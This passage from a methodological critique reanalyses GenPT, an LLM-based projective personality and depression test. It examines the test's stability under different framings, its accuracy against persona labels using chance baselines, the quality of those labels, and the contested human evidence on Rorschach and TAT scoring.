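| Depression | Questionnaire | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.52 ↓ | 0.51 ↓ |
| | GenPT, Qwen3-8B | −0.17 | −0.08 | 0.55 ↓ | 0.50 |
| | GenPT, Phi-4-mini | −0.07 | −0.20 | 0.62 ↓ | 0.60 ↓ |
| | GenPT, Intern-S1 | −0.20 | −0.15 | 0.82 ↓ | 0.57 ↑ |
| Suicide risk | Questionnaire | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.71 ↓ | 0.88 ↓ |
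| | GenPT, Qwen3-8B | −0.11 | 0.05 | 0.56 ↓ | 0.60 ↑ |
| | GenPT, Phi-4-mini | 0.01 | −0.07 | 0.50 | 0.60 ↓ |
| | GenPT, Intern-S1 | −0.42 | −0.05 | 0.55 ↑ | 0.78 ↑ |

The suicide questionnaire shows the clearest bias. Most of its answers hold steady, but those that change move mainly towards better health. Wang and colleagues call this "a textbook fake-good signature". That description fits the job interview, although an examinee told to show its best self is partly following instructions. It fits the counseling room less well. There the examinee was asked to be honest, yet its changed answers moved even more consistently towards health, so the shift may not come from a wish to impress. On the depression questionnaire, changes towards better and worse health nearly balance.

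GenPT does best on the Big Five with Qwen3-8B as the scorer. Agreement across framings is moderate and the changes have almost no consistent direction, which is close to the "stable and unbiased" cell of the scheme. Some of that stability may come from the anime characters' names, since a scorer that recognizes Megumin in her stories could give her the same ratings under any framing.

However, DCR is a poor measure of flattery for the Big Five. Wang and colleagues argue that the traits have no single desirable direction, but Okada and colleagues treat low neuroticism and high scores on the other four traits as desirable. If a framing pushed all five traits in the flattering direction and changed the same number of ratings on each, only four fifths of the changes would be upward, so DCR would be 0.8 even though every change was flattering.

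On depression and suicide risk, GenPT's κ ranges from −0.42 to 0.05, and ten of the 12 values are negative. A client's level in the neutral version would be almost no help in predicting the level GenPT assigns to the same client at a job interview. Wang and colleagues still conclude that GenPT resists social desirability bias on these tasks, because no scorer combines a high κ with a high DCR in the healthy direction.

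### Random ratings would pass too

A scorer that ignored the stories and gave each client a random level from 0 to 3 would pass Wang and colleagues' test for bias. Failing the test requires both a high κ and a high DCR, and this scorer's κ would be near zero.

Its DCR would also be close to GenPT's. DCR can't fall below 0.5, and a small number of changes will rarely split evenly between rises and falls. If ten ratings change, each equally likely to rise or fall, DCR averages about 0.62. GenPT's 12 values for depression and suicide risk average 0.60.

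Each client gets one level per task, so some of the published ratios also show how many levels changed. With at most 15 changes, a DCR of 0.55 can only be 6 out of 11. So when Qwen3-8B scored depression, 11 of the 15 clients got a different level at the job interview than in the neutral version. Intern-S1 also changed 11 levels for both depression (0.82, or 9 out of 11) and suicide risk (0.55, or 6 out of 11). Two random draws from four equally likely levels differ three quarters of the time, or for about 11 of 15 clients.

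Intern-S1's 0.82 is also a problem for the claim of resistance because, under the framing that asks for a good impression, it is in the healthy direction and exceeds the suicide questionnaire's 0.71. Wang and colleagues don't discuss this value. It falls outside their definition of bias only because κ is −0.20. Their scheme would classify it as a real response to new content, although the job interview adds no new content about the client.

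This one value doesn't prove bias, though. Eleven coin tosses split at least as unevenly as 9 to 2 about 6.5% of the time. If each of the 12 cells were 11 independent coin tosses, the chance of at least one such split would be slightly better than even.

With so few changes, the experiment could also easily miss a real bias. When there are 11 changes, at least ten must go in the same direction to pass a conventional significance test. If a framing really sent 70% of the changes towards health, about the share seen on the suicide questionnaire under the job-interview framing, the test would detect that bias only about 11% of the time.

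Okada and colleagues anticipated this problem in their work on flattering answers, noting that a response format could show almost no bias simply because it suppressed the differences between personas. So they also checked that their low-bias format recovered the personas' traits. A similar defense of GenPT would need evidence that the risk readings are repeatable or that they match the labels.

### Is the sample too small for kappa?

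Wang and colleagues attribute the low and negative κ values for depression and suicide risk to a small sample. Each client has only one level of each, so κ is calculated from 15 ratings per task, compared with 75 for the Big Five. They treat DCR as the "primary signal" instead of κ.

They are right that 15 ratings make κ imprecise. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for researchers, recommends reporting confidence intervals for this reason, but warns that small samples can make them too wide to be useful. Wang and colleagues report no intervals. Still, imprecision should scatter estimates on both sides of the true value. If GenPT's true agreement were 0.6, some of the 12 estimates should be above 0.6, but the highest is 0.05. The estimates aren't independent, because the scorers read the same responses, so one unusual set of stories could lower many of them together. Even so, sample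 size alone is a weak explanation for the low agreement.

*A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* explains that κ can be low despite high raw agreement when most ratings fall into one category. That would be a better defense, but it can't apply where 11 of 15 levels changed, because raw agreement there was only 27%. Wang and colleagues could show whether it applies to the other cells by publishing the raw agreement and the number of clients at each level.

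Switching to DCR doesn't solve the sample-size problem either, because DCR ignores every client whose level stays the same. If 15 ratings are too few for κ, the 11 that DCR uses are also too few.

The comparison with the questionnaires has another flaw. The depression questionnaire's DCR of 0.51 requires at least 35 changed ratings, but there were only 15 clients. Wang and colleagues must therefore have counted each client's 21 answers separately on this questionnaire, but only one overall level per client for GenPT.

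Pooling answers in this way can produce a high κ even when a questionnaire doesn't distinguish between clients. Suppose every client answers 2 to the item about sleep and 0 to the item about guilt, under both framings. Agreement is perfect and κ is 1, but the clerk and the retired teacher have identical scores. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* says κ can be read roughly as the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between patients. With pooled answers, differences between items add to that share. To compare the two methods fairly, the researchers would need to convert each client's questionnaire total into a level from 0 to 3 and calculate κ from those 15 levels. The gap between 0.77 and −0.17 might then shrink, but the published figures aren't enough to tell by how much.

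### What else may have changed?

The framing may not have been the only difference between conditions. Each session uses only some of the available pictures and sentence openings, and Wang and colleagues don't state whether a client received the same ones under every framing. If they drew new sets each time from the preprint's pools, two sessions would share on average about two of the eight pictures and four of the 20 openings. A client might then get a bleaker reading because of a bleaker picture. The questionnaires don't have this problem because their items are fixed.

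A model can write a different story each time it receives the same prompt. Measuring this variation requires running the neutral version twice, and Wang and colleagues don't report doing so. A diagram in the conference version of their paper lists "Test–retest stability" among the things they evaluate, but the paper gives no result for it.

The low κ values are hard to interpret without a repeated neutral session. If two neutral sessions agreed with a κ of 0.7, the drop to about zero would show that framing strongly disrupts GenPT, although not in a consistent direction. If two neutral sessions also had a κ of about zero, the readings would be unstable even when the framing stayed the same, and changing it might have no effect. GenPT would not be a steady measure of risk in either case.

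Other studies have measured this kind of background variation for questionnaires. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.61 for openness scores when models played the same persona in independent sessions. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), 50 models saw three items twice with identical prompts and gave exactly the same answer in 70.5% of the valid pairs. Averages over a different set of 35 repeated items correlated at 0.915 between presentations, so averaging can evidently produce steady scores even when individual answers vary. GenPT's final risk levels show little sign of this benefit, although GenPT also averages over pictures and sentences.

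The two runs in *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) differed only in the random draw of each answer, which isolates the noise from generating text. Repeat runs would still be necessary at temperature 0, the setting that minimizes random choice. Outputs can still vary because of numerical effects and unannounced model updates, according to *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025).

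Reliability also limits how accurate a test can appear. As Lin (2025) explains in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a measure's correlation with any outside record can't exceed the square root of its reliability. A reliability of 0.40 allows a correlation of at most about 0.63. GenPT's reliability under neutral conditions is unknown, so its limit is unknown too. If its reliability were as low as 0.05, the limit would be about 0.22.

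### After a counseling conversation

A test that never changed would be useless for tracking recovery. In the second experiment, Wang and colleagues therefore placed a counseling conversation before the test. A sympathetic psychologist helps the client to see problems differently, cope with them and find support. They expected depression and suicide risk to fall, and measured the average change in each reading from the neutral version. Their chart shows only the size of the change:

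| Method | Depression | Suicide risk |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| GenPT, Qwen3-8B | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| GenPT, Intern-S1 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| GenPT, Phi-4-mini | 0.00 | 0.07 |

With Qwen3-8B as the scorer, depression fell by an average of 0.80 of a level, or a net 12 levels across the 15 clients. According to the paper's introduction, this was the expected direction. The net change was one level with Intern-S1 and zero with Phi-4-mini. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the response depends on the scorer and suggest that Qwen3-8B tracks the effects of the counseling better.

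How unusual a change of 0.80 is depends on how much the readings vary when nothing happens. If the scorer chose among the four levels at random, the average difference between two readings of 15 clients would have a standard deviation of √(2.5/15), or about 0.41. A change of at least 0.80 in either direction would then occur in roughly one of every 20 comparisons, and GenPT made six, using three scorers and two kinds of risk. If random variation only moved clients between two neighboring levels, the standard deviation would be about 0.18, and a change of 0.80 would be very unlikely to occur by chance. A neutral repeat would show which case is closer to the truth.

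The averages can also hide changes that cancel out. Phi-4-mini's average change of zero could mean that no client's level changed, or that seven rose by one level and seven fell by one. Wang and colleagues say they also report κ for this experiment, but they print neither κ nor DCR for it. Readers therefore can't apply the paper's scheme to the one condition where it predicts a low κ and a high DCR.

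They conclude that GenPT with Qwen3-8B "shifts under content change but not under framing change". The claim about framing is wrong for depression, because 11 of the 15 levels changed under the job-interview framing. Six fell and five rose, so the average stayed nearly unchanged while most individual readings moved, and the individual readings matter to anyone using the test to assess a particular client.

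The claim that GenPT responded about ten times as strongly as the questionnaire is also doubtful. The questionnaire's change of 0.08 can't be an average of 15 whole-number changes, because that would have to be a multiple of 1/15. It may instead be the average change per answer, which would add up to about 1.7 points on the total score across 21 answers. The standard band for moderate depression covers nine points, from 20 to 28, so the questionnaire would have changed by about a fifth of a level, and GenPT's response would be about four times as large.

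A conversation can change questionnaire scores, as the interviewer's manner changed the anxiety scores in Khadangi and colleagues' study. That result also suggests another explanation for the 0.80. The examinee still has the counselor's hopeful language in its context when it writes its stories, and it may simply continue in the same tone. Brighter stories would then lower the depression reading whether or not the model was portraying a recovered client.

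## Do the readings match the withheld labels?

GenPT's depression reading matched the recorded level for 3 of the 15 counseling clients with one scoring model, and for 6 of the 15 with each of the other two. Wang and colleagues report these results as proportions to three decimal places, which can obscure how few personas there are, so the table shows counts instead. For MBTI, it shows the number of wrong letters out of a possible 60 (15 characters with four letters each).

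| Method | Depression, correct out of 15 | Suicide risk, correct out of 15 | Big Five, correct out of 75 | MBTI, wrong letters out of 60 (average per character) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 2 | 3 | 28 | 11 (0.73) |
| GenPT, Qwen3-8B | 3 | 6 | 25 | 18 (1.20) |
| GenPT, Phi-4-mini | 6 | 4 | 18 | 33 (2.20) |
| GenPT, Intern-S1 | 6 | 1 | 22 | 25 (1.67) |
| Expected from even guessing | 3.75 | 3.75 | 15 | 30 (2.00) |

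Wang and colleagues conclude that questionnaires remain competitive for measuring personality, and that GenPT is "the method of choice" for targets that involve emotion and depend on narrative, such as depression. The counts support the first conclusion much better than the second.

### Six clients out of fifteen

GenPT's best score on either risk is 6 out of 15 (40%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four levels. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 20% to 64%, so the true accuracy could be worse than guessing or fairly good. Random guessing would get 6 or more right about 15% of the time.

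GenPT also had six attempts, one for each combination of three scorers and two kinds of risk. If the attempts were independent, guessing would produce at least one score of 6 or more about 62% of the time. The scorers read the same stories, so the attempts aren't independent, but the total is still informative. GenPT got 26 of 90 risk readings right, and guessing would average 22.5.

Guessing each level equally often is a weak baseline, because some levels are more common than others. The clients' labels come from the depression dialogues that *AnnaAgent* builds on. *D4* (Yao, Shi and colleagues, 2022) lists 430 dialogues with no depression, 342 with mild, 368 with moderate and 199 with severe depression. A rule that ignored the stories and answered 0 (no depression) for everyone would be right for 32% of these clients. In a random sample of 15, it would get 6 or more right about a third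 of the time.

The same rule of always answering 0 probably does better than GenPT on suicide risk. Yao and colleagues give suicide risk levels for the 478 volunteers whose symptoms the dialogues portray, and 338 (71%) were at level 0. Depressed volunteers make up a larger share of the dialogues than of the volunteers, so the share at level 0 should be lower in the dialogues. A rough adjustment, which assumes that everyone at risk of suicide was also depressed, still leaves about 56% at level 0. *Leveraging Evidence-Guided LLMs to Enhance Trustworthy Depression Diagnosis* (Yuan, Tamo and colleagues, 2025) also describes 0 as the dominant score for both risks. At 56%, always answering 0 would be right for about eight clients out of 15, while GenPT's best scorer was right for six.

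A rule that always answers 0 would miss every client in danger. Exact matches are a poor measure here because they give this useless rule a good score and can also give a good test a bad one. Suppose a depression questionnaire ranks clients perfectly but reads one level too high, so that level 0 becomes 1, level 1 becomes 2, and levels 2 and 3 both become 3. It would match the label only for the severe clients, who make up 15% of the dialogues, or about 2 in 15. A questionnaire that rated everybody as severe would also match about 2 in 15. The published result for the questionnaire is 2 in 15, so we can't tell from it which of these two instruments the questionnaire resembles.

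The first possibility is plausible. *The Average Patient* found that models playing patients tend to report more severe symptoms than the severity they were given calls for. Wang and colleagues convert questionnaire totals into levels using clinical cut-offs designed for people, so inflated answers would push clients into higher levels.

A table of recorded levels against readings for each method would show how far the misses were from the recorded level, whether the method favored one level, and whether it ever correctly identified a severe case. Wang and colleagues could also have reported weighted kappa against the labels, but they used it only to measure stability.

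The depression scale is also unclear. The text of the conference version gives it four levels, from 0 to 3, but a diagram and a table of symbols list five, from 0 to 4. If the diagnostician chose among five levels, any reading of 4 would automatically have been wrong.

### Did GenPT beat the questionnaire?

The largest difference is on depression, where one method gave 6 correct readings and the other gave 2. Both methods assessed the same 15 clients, so a proper comparison uses only the clients for whom exactly one method was right. The published totals don't identify those clients, but they limit how many there could be.

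In the best case for GenPT, the questionnaire's two successes were among GenPT's six, so GenPT won on four clients and lost on none. If each method were equally likely to win a client, a 4 to 0 split in either direction would happen 12.5% of the time. In the worst case, the two methods succeeded on entirely different clients, giving a 6 to 2 split, and a split at least that uneven would happen about 29% of the time. The difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, however the successes overlapped. On suicide risk, where the largest difference is 6 against 3, even the most favorable overlap gives 25%.

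Wang and colleagues argue instead that the gap between GenPT and the questionnaire on the risk tasks is "wider than the spread across the three backbones" (the three scoring models). If so, GenPT's advantage would not depend on which scorer a researcher picked.

| | Best GenPT scorer minus questionnaire | Average GenPT scorer minus questionnaire | Best GenPT scorer minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|
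| Depression | 0.27 (4 clients) | 0.20 (3 clients) | 0.20 (3 clients) |
| Suicide risk | 0.20 (3 clients) | 0.04 (0.7 clients) | 0.33 (5 clients) |

The claim is true of depression if we take the best scorer, but false of suicide risk however we calculate it. With Intern-S1 as the scorer, GenPT produced one correct reading of suicide risk, compared with three from the questionnaire. Wang and colleagues mention only Qwen3-8B's 0.40 for suicide risk in the text, and Intern-S1's 0.067 appears only in the table. Intern-S1 is also one of the two best scorers for depression, so a researcher who chose a scorer based on one risk could end up with the worst one for the other.

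### The named characters

Qwen3-8B's MBTI result is the most clearly above chance, with 18 of 60 letters wrong. Tossing a coin for each letter would do that well only about once in 750 attempts.

But coin tosses are again too weak a baseline. In Park and colleagues' list of public-vote types, 11 of the 15 characters have an N (for intuition) and 11 have a P (for perceiving). If GenPT used the same types, answering ENFP for every character would get only 22 letters wrong, or 1.47 per character. Qwen3-8B gets four fewer letters wrong than this fixed answer, while Intern-S1 and Phi-4-mini get more wrong. The questionnaire produces half as many errors as the fixed answer, so its results must reflect real differences between the characters, whether from their profiles or from what the model learned about them in training.

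Choosing ENFP as the fixed answer requires knowing in hindsight which letters are common in this set. Even so, a margin of four letters is too small to credit GenPT with reading personality from stories.

This is also the task on which leakage through names is most likely; Megumin, for example, habitually introduces herself. Park and colleagues provide some evidence about how much models remember. They asked models 450 questions about the 15 characters without supplying background material. GPT-4.1 answered 49.56% correctly, Gemma3-27B 27.56% and Qwen3-32B 18.89%. GenPT's scorer, Qwen3-8B, is a smaller model from the same family as Qwen3-32B, so it probably knows few details about the characters and is somewhat less likely to have simply recognized them. However, a four-letter type is much easier to memorize than the plot of a series, and the unnamed examinee model may know the characters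 as well as GPT-4.1 does.

The Big Five results also look better than guessing. Choosing evenly among five levels would give 15 correct out of 75, while GenPT with Qwen3-8B got 25 and the questionnaire got 28. But the right baseline depends on how Wang and colleagues converted two-way labels into five levels, which they don't explain. Suppose they turned each letter into one fixed level, such as 2 for the low side of a trait and 4 for the high side. Each trait would then have only two possible answers, and always choosing the more common one would give 48 correct, far more than either method got. Any reading of 3, the middle level, would be wrong by construction. If the conversion used all five levels, always choosing the most common level would do less well, and the results would look better by comparison.

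### How instability limits accuracy

GenPT's risk readings can't track the labels closely if they are as unstable between identical sessions as they are between framings. The square root of a test's reliability limits its correlation with any outside record, and classical test theory explains why. Treat each reading X as the sum of a stable part T and an error that is unrelated to anything else. If Y is the label, then

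correlation(X, Y) = correlation(T, Y) × √(reliability of X).

The first factor on the right can't exceed 1, which gives the limit. Labels contain errors of their own, and these lower it further:

correlation(X, Y) ≤ √(reliability of X × reliability of Y).

For example, a test with a reliability of 0.36 could correlate at most 0.6 with error-free labels. If the clinicians' labels had a reliability of 0.64, the limit would be √(0.36 × 0.64), or 0.48.

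GenPT's kappa values shouldn't be used in this formula because they compare different framings instead of identical sessions. Kappa can also fall when correlation doesn't, for example if a job interview lowered every client's reading by exactly one level. Only seven of the 15 clients in the accuracy test also took part in the stability test. Finally, the limit applies to correlations, but Wang and colleagues report exact matches.

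GenPT can be a valid measure of depression only if repeated neutral sessions agree with one another considerably better than neutral sessions agree with job-interview sessions. Otherwise, its six correct depression readings came from luck or from a tendency to assign common levels.

### Interviews with the same characters

Before GenPT, researchers had other ways to test whether a model reproduces a character's personality. *From Persona to Personalization* (2024), a survey of role-playing models, treats psychological scales such as the Big Five Inventory as one measure of how faithfully a model plays its character. In *InCharacter* (2023), Wang, Xiao and colleagues, a different group from GenPT's, proposed interviewing the model in character because they saw drawbacks in asking it to rate itself. Their method falls between a questionnaire and a projective test because the character answers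 in its own words but the questions come from a psychological scale.

Park and colleagues applied this kind of interview to the 15 anime characters that GenPT later used. They asked GPT-4.1, in each role, 60 questions from an MBTI test and compared the resulting types with the public votes. One question is whether the character feels comfortable approaching someone interesting and starting a conversation. Because the character documents are so long, the system retrieves relevant passages before each answer. The researchers improved the retrieval step by step:

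| What the model received for each question | Wrong letters out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Passages that resemble the question | 21 |
| The same, from a document divided more carefully | 19 |
| Passages that allow an inference about the character | 15 |
| The same, plus the beliefs and psychological traits inferred from them | 9 |

The first version does about as well as answering ENFP for everyone. The last version makes half as many errors as GenPT's best scorer and slightly fewer than GenPT's questionnaire. On the Big Five, it gets 61 of 75 two-way letters right, while the best single answer given for everyone would get 48.

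The final step, which added a description of the character's beliefs and psychological traits, brought the largest improvement. GenPT's prompt has slots for the same two things, so its examinee starts with roughly the information that helped most in the interviews. The questionnaire's 11 errors suggest that the examinee can use this information when the questions are direct. Much of it seems to be lost between the pictures and the final type. However, the interviews used GPT-4.1 throughout, and GenPT's scoring models are much smaller, so the loss may be due more to the scorers than to the stories.

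Like questionnaires, interviews have the weakness that their questions reveal what they measure. A high interview score shows that the answers can reflect information in the profile, which is a lower standard than GenPT's own.

### How good are the labels?

Accuracy can also be low because the labels are wrong. The anime characters' labels record the opinions of visitors to a website. This standard is defensible, since a fictional character has no personality beyond what the work and its audience provide, and Park and colleagues describe the types as the result of thousands of votes. But a vote yields one letter whether the audience was nearly unanimous or evenly split, and neither Park and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report the vote shares.

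Voters classify Light Yagami, the student in *Death Note* who kills people by writing down their names, as ENTJ. Park and colleagues tested six retrieval methods on him, and all six produced INTJ. All six used GPT-4.1, so one model may have repeated the same mistake. INTJ could also be a defensible reading of a secretive character, even though the scoring counts it as an error.

The votes are not fully independent of the models either, since online discussions of a character influence both the voters and the models' training data.

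The depression labels have a more clinical origin, but they are further from real patients than Wang and colleagues suggest in *AnnaAgent*. They call the underlying conversations real counseling, but Yao and colleagues describe them as simulations. First, 478 volunteers answered a chatbot's fixed questions about their symptoms, and 68 of them reported a clinical diagnosis of depression. Crowd workers then acted out consultations based on the answers, some as doctors and some as patients. Most of those playing patients were not depressed. Psychiatrists and psychotherapists discarded unsuitable dialogues and graded the rest, using both the volunteer's answers and the conversation. Of more than 4,400 dialogues, 1,339 passed all the checks.

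The label is therefore a professional's judgment of an acted conversation about a real person's self-reported symptoms. Yao and colleagues don't report how often two clinicians would give the same grade, so the label's reliability is unknown. They also warn that the acting patients' language is "not sufficient for the classification of depression" and recommend using the data to build better consultation systems instead.

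Their published example shows how the sources can disagree. The volunteer is a 21-year-old student who reports a loss of interest, fatigue, low confidence, unstable relationships and difficulty functioning in daily life. In the acted conversation, the student is anxious about an entrance exam but keeps up with coursework and has no thoughts of suicide. In the summary, the clinician writes that the student still functions relatively well socially, and grades the depression as moderate and the suicide risk as none. A model might play a more impaired person if its persona profile were written from the volunteer's answers rather than from the conversation, although the label would be the same.

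The finer distinctions are especially hard to recover from a list of symptoms. Yao and colleagues found that summaries of moderate and severe cases mention the same number of symptoms on average, and concluded that telling them apart requires details such as how long each symptom has lasted and how bad it is. If GenPT's profiles omit those details, an examinee can't reliably portray the difference between levels 2 and 3, however good the test is.

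*AnnaAgent* also gives each client a recent life event, picked at random from those that suit the client's age, gender, job and relationship status. If GenPT's profiles include these events, a client with a label of 0 could have a recent misfortune that the clinician never heard about. A bleak story would then be a reasonable response to the profile but would count as a mistake.

Yao and colleagues also tested how well a program can recover the grades from the conversations. They trained three language models on the dialogues and had them classify new ones. With four levels of depression, the models were right 45% to 53% of the time when they read up to 512 tokens from the middle of a conversation, and 66% to 72% of the time when they read the clinicians' symptom summaries. For suicide risk, the figure was 64% to 68% from the conversations. Yuan and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini came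 close to these results when it graded the dialogues directly. (Their much higher headline accuracy, up to 88%, measures agreement with diagnoses that GPT-4o-mini itself produced.)

GenPT's 40% on depression looks better against these figures than against 100%. Its scorers were not trained on the labels and saw only a model's stories, inkblot answers and unfinished sentences, never the client's own account of the symptoms. If a larger sample confirmed the 40%, it would be a respectable result for such an indirect method. On suicide risk, GenPT's three scorers averaged 24%, far below the classifiers' results from the conversations.

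## How much of the reading comes from the scorer?

Because GenPT's three scoring models scored the same responses, any difference between their estimates for a persona comes from the scoring. Their accuracy counts give a minimum for how often they disagreed. On suicide risk, Qwen3-8B matched the labels for six of the 15 clients and Intern-S1 matched one, so they gave different levels to at least five clients. On MBTI, Qwen3-8B got 18 of the 60 letters wrong and Phi-4-mini got 33 wrong, so they disagreed on at least 15 letters.

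The true disagreement could be much larger, because two scorers can get different clients wrong. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the scorers agreed. They also don't report scoring the same responses twice with one model, so some of the disagreement may be random variation within each scorer.

### What clinicians can read from inkblots and stories

Human scorers also disagree. In *The Scientific Status of Projective Techniques*, Lilienfeld, Wood and Garb (2000) found that only about half the variables in the Comprehensive System, John Exner's widely used rules for the Rorschach, reached a scoring reliability of .85. They concluded that research supported only a small number of Rorschach and TAT scores.

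In one study they describe, two graduate students with at least three years of coding experience scored the records of 20 patients and 20 other people. Their median agreement was in the low .80s, but agreement on the worst variable was about .20. Agreement on the percentage of answers that fit the blot badly was .62 in one group and .66 in the other. GenPT also counts badly fitting answers and gives them triple weight in its cognitive score.

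Lilienfeld and colleagues also argue that the system's norms make healthy people look ill. When other researchers tested 123 Californian adults who were not patients, about one in six scored in the pathological range on an index of schizophrenia.

A later review, *The validity of individual Rorschach variables* (Mihura, Meyer and colleagues, 2013), was more favorable. It combined the peer-reviewed studies of the system's 65 main variables. On average, the variables correlated at .27 with external evidence such as diagnoses and observers' ratings. If half of a group had a condition and a test flagged half of the group, a correlation of .27 would mean the test classified about 64% of people correctly. The researchers rated the support as good or excellent for 30 variables, modest for 10, and little or none for 13. The other 12 had no relevant studies.

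In people, Rorschach scores had an average correlation of only .08 with self-reports, so a disagreement between GenPT and a questionnaire doesn't show that either one has failed.

Critics Wood, Garb and colleagues (2015) accepted part of this review in *A Second Look at the Validity of Widely Used Rorschach Indices*. They agreed that the cognitive scores were valid, including those for how well answers fit the blot and for disordered thinking. For these scores, they withdrew Garb's 1999 call for a moratorium on using the Rorschach in clinics and courts.

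Wood and colleagues were less convinced by the scores for emotion. The review had put the validity of shading answers, as a measure of distress, at .37. Their own estimate fell from .41 to .22 when they changed some of the comparison groups, and then to .09 when they added ten studies, nine of them dissertations. Color answers kept a high correlation of .41 with the chosen criteria, but patients with borderline personality disorder, a condition marked by intense and unstable emotions, had nearly average color scores. Wood and colleagues concluded that nobody knows what the color score measures.

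The reviewers rejected this reanalysis in *Standards, accuracy, and questions of bias in Rorschach meta-analyses* (2015). They alleged data errors, omitted studies and weak dissertations, and objected that their critics had not checked the reliability of their own coding. In *On Conducting Construct Validity Meta-Analyses for the Rorschach*, Mihura, Meyer and colleagues answered the opposite criticism, from two authors who endorsed the favorable results but disputed the same method where it found 13 variables unsupported.

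The table compares this evidence with the components of GenPT's inkblot scores. The correlations come from studies of people and apply to single variables. Wang and colleagues don't report testing their four formulas on people.

| GenPT's inkblot score | Main ingredients | Evidence from people |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive processing | Fit to the blot, disordered thinking | Both sides accept these as valid |
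| Affective regulation | Color, shading | Color: about .4, but its meaning is disputed. Shading: .37 or .09, depending on the analysis |
| Interpersonal relations | Human movement, cooperation | Human movement: related to mental ability. Cooperation: .31 |
| Stress coping | Movement and color, minus signs of stress | .31 for the equivalent clinical score, which correlates at only .34 with itself after three months |

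According to Scientific American's *What's Wrong with This Picture?*, the Rorschach can help identify schizophrenia and other conditions with disordered thinking, but it does not consistently detect depression.

The most promising evidence on suicide concerns the Suicide Constellation, a combination of signs that GenPT doesn't calculate. Wood and colleagues found three studies that compared it with actual attempts or deaths, with correlations of .00, .54 and .51. The .54 is probably inflated because the researchers tested the signs on the same people they had used to choose them.

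The evidence on picture stories is also disputed. In *TAT-Based Personality Measures Have Considerable Validity*, Woike and McAdams called the 2000 review slanted. Dzega and colleagues cite studies in which trained raters scored stories reliably with SCORS-G, and in which its scales for complexity and social causality distinguished clinical from nonclinical groups.

### Signs that only seem to work

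Judges can also agree with one another and still be wrong. In 1967, the psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman asked clinicians which features of a patient's drawing of a person went with which symptoms. The clinicians agreed strongly on some pairings. According to *Illusory Correlation* (2021), 91% said that atypical eyes tended to indicate suspiciousness. The Chapmans then showed students drawings paired with symptoms so that no feature was related to any symptom. The students still reported many of the same links as the clinicians, an effect the Chapmans called illusory correlation.

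In 1969, the Chapmans found the same effect with Rorschach answers and male homosexuality, which American psychiatrists then classified as a disorder. Clinicians mostly named signs that had an obvious verbal association with homosexuality but no support from research, and they overlooked two less obvious signs that research did support. Students who studied invented records made the same mistake, even when the Chapmans had written the records so that the less obvious signs were in fact related to homosexuality.

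GenPT's scorers can't make quite this mistake, because they score one persona at a time and get no feedback on whether an estimate was right. But they could repeat the mistakes of earlier judges, because clinical books and case reports describe many popular signs, and a model trained on them may learn a sign because it appears often, whether or not it is valid. None of the studies described here that used models as scorers tested for this.

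GenPT's formulas include some disputed signs, regardless of which model scores the responses. Wang and colleagues associate shading answers with helplessness and depth answers with painful introspection, and they subtract a point from their affective score for each. If the critics are right about shading, counting shading answers perfectly would still mostly add noise to the score.

A sign that is invalid for people could still work when one model scores another's responses. Suppose that atypical eyes are unrelated to suspicion in real patients, but many texts link the two. A model playing a suspicious person might give a character atypical eyes, and a scorer trained on similar texts might infer suspicion from them. The scorer's estimate would match the label because both models had learned the same association. High accuracy on simulated patients would therefore not show that a sign is valid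 for real ones.

### How well do models score?

The best evidence that models can score stories comes from a check Dzega and colleagues ran before rating their 945 stories. The SCORS-G guidelines include 92 example stories, each with average ratings from two to eight trained raters. The raters' agreement (intraclass correlation) was above 0.6. Dzega and colleagues had each candidate model score 90 of these stories three times, leaving out the two that some models had refused to rate.

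| | Four best scoring models |
|---|---|
| Average difference from the experts' ratings | 0.59 to 0.66 points |
| Rank correlation with the experts | 0.60 to 0.68 |
| Rank correlation between a model's own repeated ratings | 0.81 to 0.89 |

The four models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. Dzega and colleagues call the models' ratings "highly consistent" with those of the experts, which is generous for correlations of 0.60 to 0.68. The models' ratings agreed considerably better between runs than with the experts' ratings, so averaging more runs would not remove most of the difference. Errors in the experts' own ratings may explain part of the gap.

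The average difference is hard to judge without a baseline. If the experts' ratings followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, a scorer that ignored the stories and always gave the average rating would be off by about 0.8 points on average. An average difference of 0.6 would then be only somewhat better.

It is also unclear how the researchers chose the four models. They describe searching for the group that agreed best with one another, but in their results they say they chose the four for their agreement with the experts. If they used the experts' ratings to choose the models, the figures in the table are probably somewhat optimistic.

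All four scorers are also among the 15 models whose stories they rated. There is no sign in the published totals that they favored their own stories, which averaged about 6.1, compared with 6.0 for the five other models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A preference for the style of their developers' models is harder to rule out. The nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 6.0 and the six from Google and Meta averaged 5.5, which could mean that the first group wrote better stories or that the scorers prefer prose like their own.

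The main limitation is that people wrote the 90 stories. Stories by models are more alike, and the 15 models' averages all fell between 5.1 and 6.7. A scorer that can separate disturbed stories from healthy ones may be much worse at ranking stories that are all fairly healthy.

Scoring errors weaken any connection between the stories and the labels. Suppose expert ratings of a set of stories correlated at 0.5 with depression, and a model's ratings correlated at 0.65 with the experts'. If the model's errors were unrelated to depression, its ratings would correlate with depression at only about 0.33 (0.5 × 0.65).

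Models did worse at counting features in inkblot answers. Csigó and Cserey gave the transcripts of their three Rorschach sessions to a model they call Anthropic 3.7 and compared its counts with their own. The model was presumably Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the four best scorers of stories. It gave the correct number of responses for Grok 3, the wrong number for GPT-4o, which had given 15, and no number for Gemini. It also miscounted features such as movement and color, and found too few human themes.

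A story rating is a single overall judgment, and a small misreading may change it by a point or not at all. Rorschach coding requires the scorer to make several decisions about each answer and then add the results exactly.

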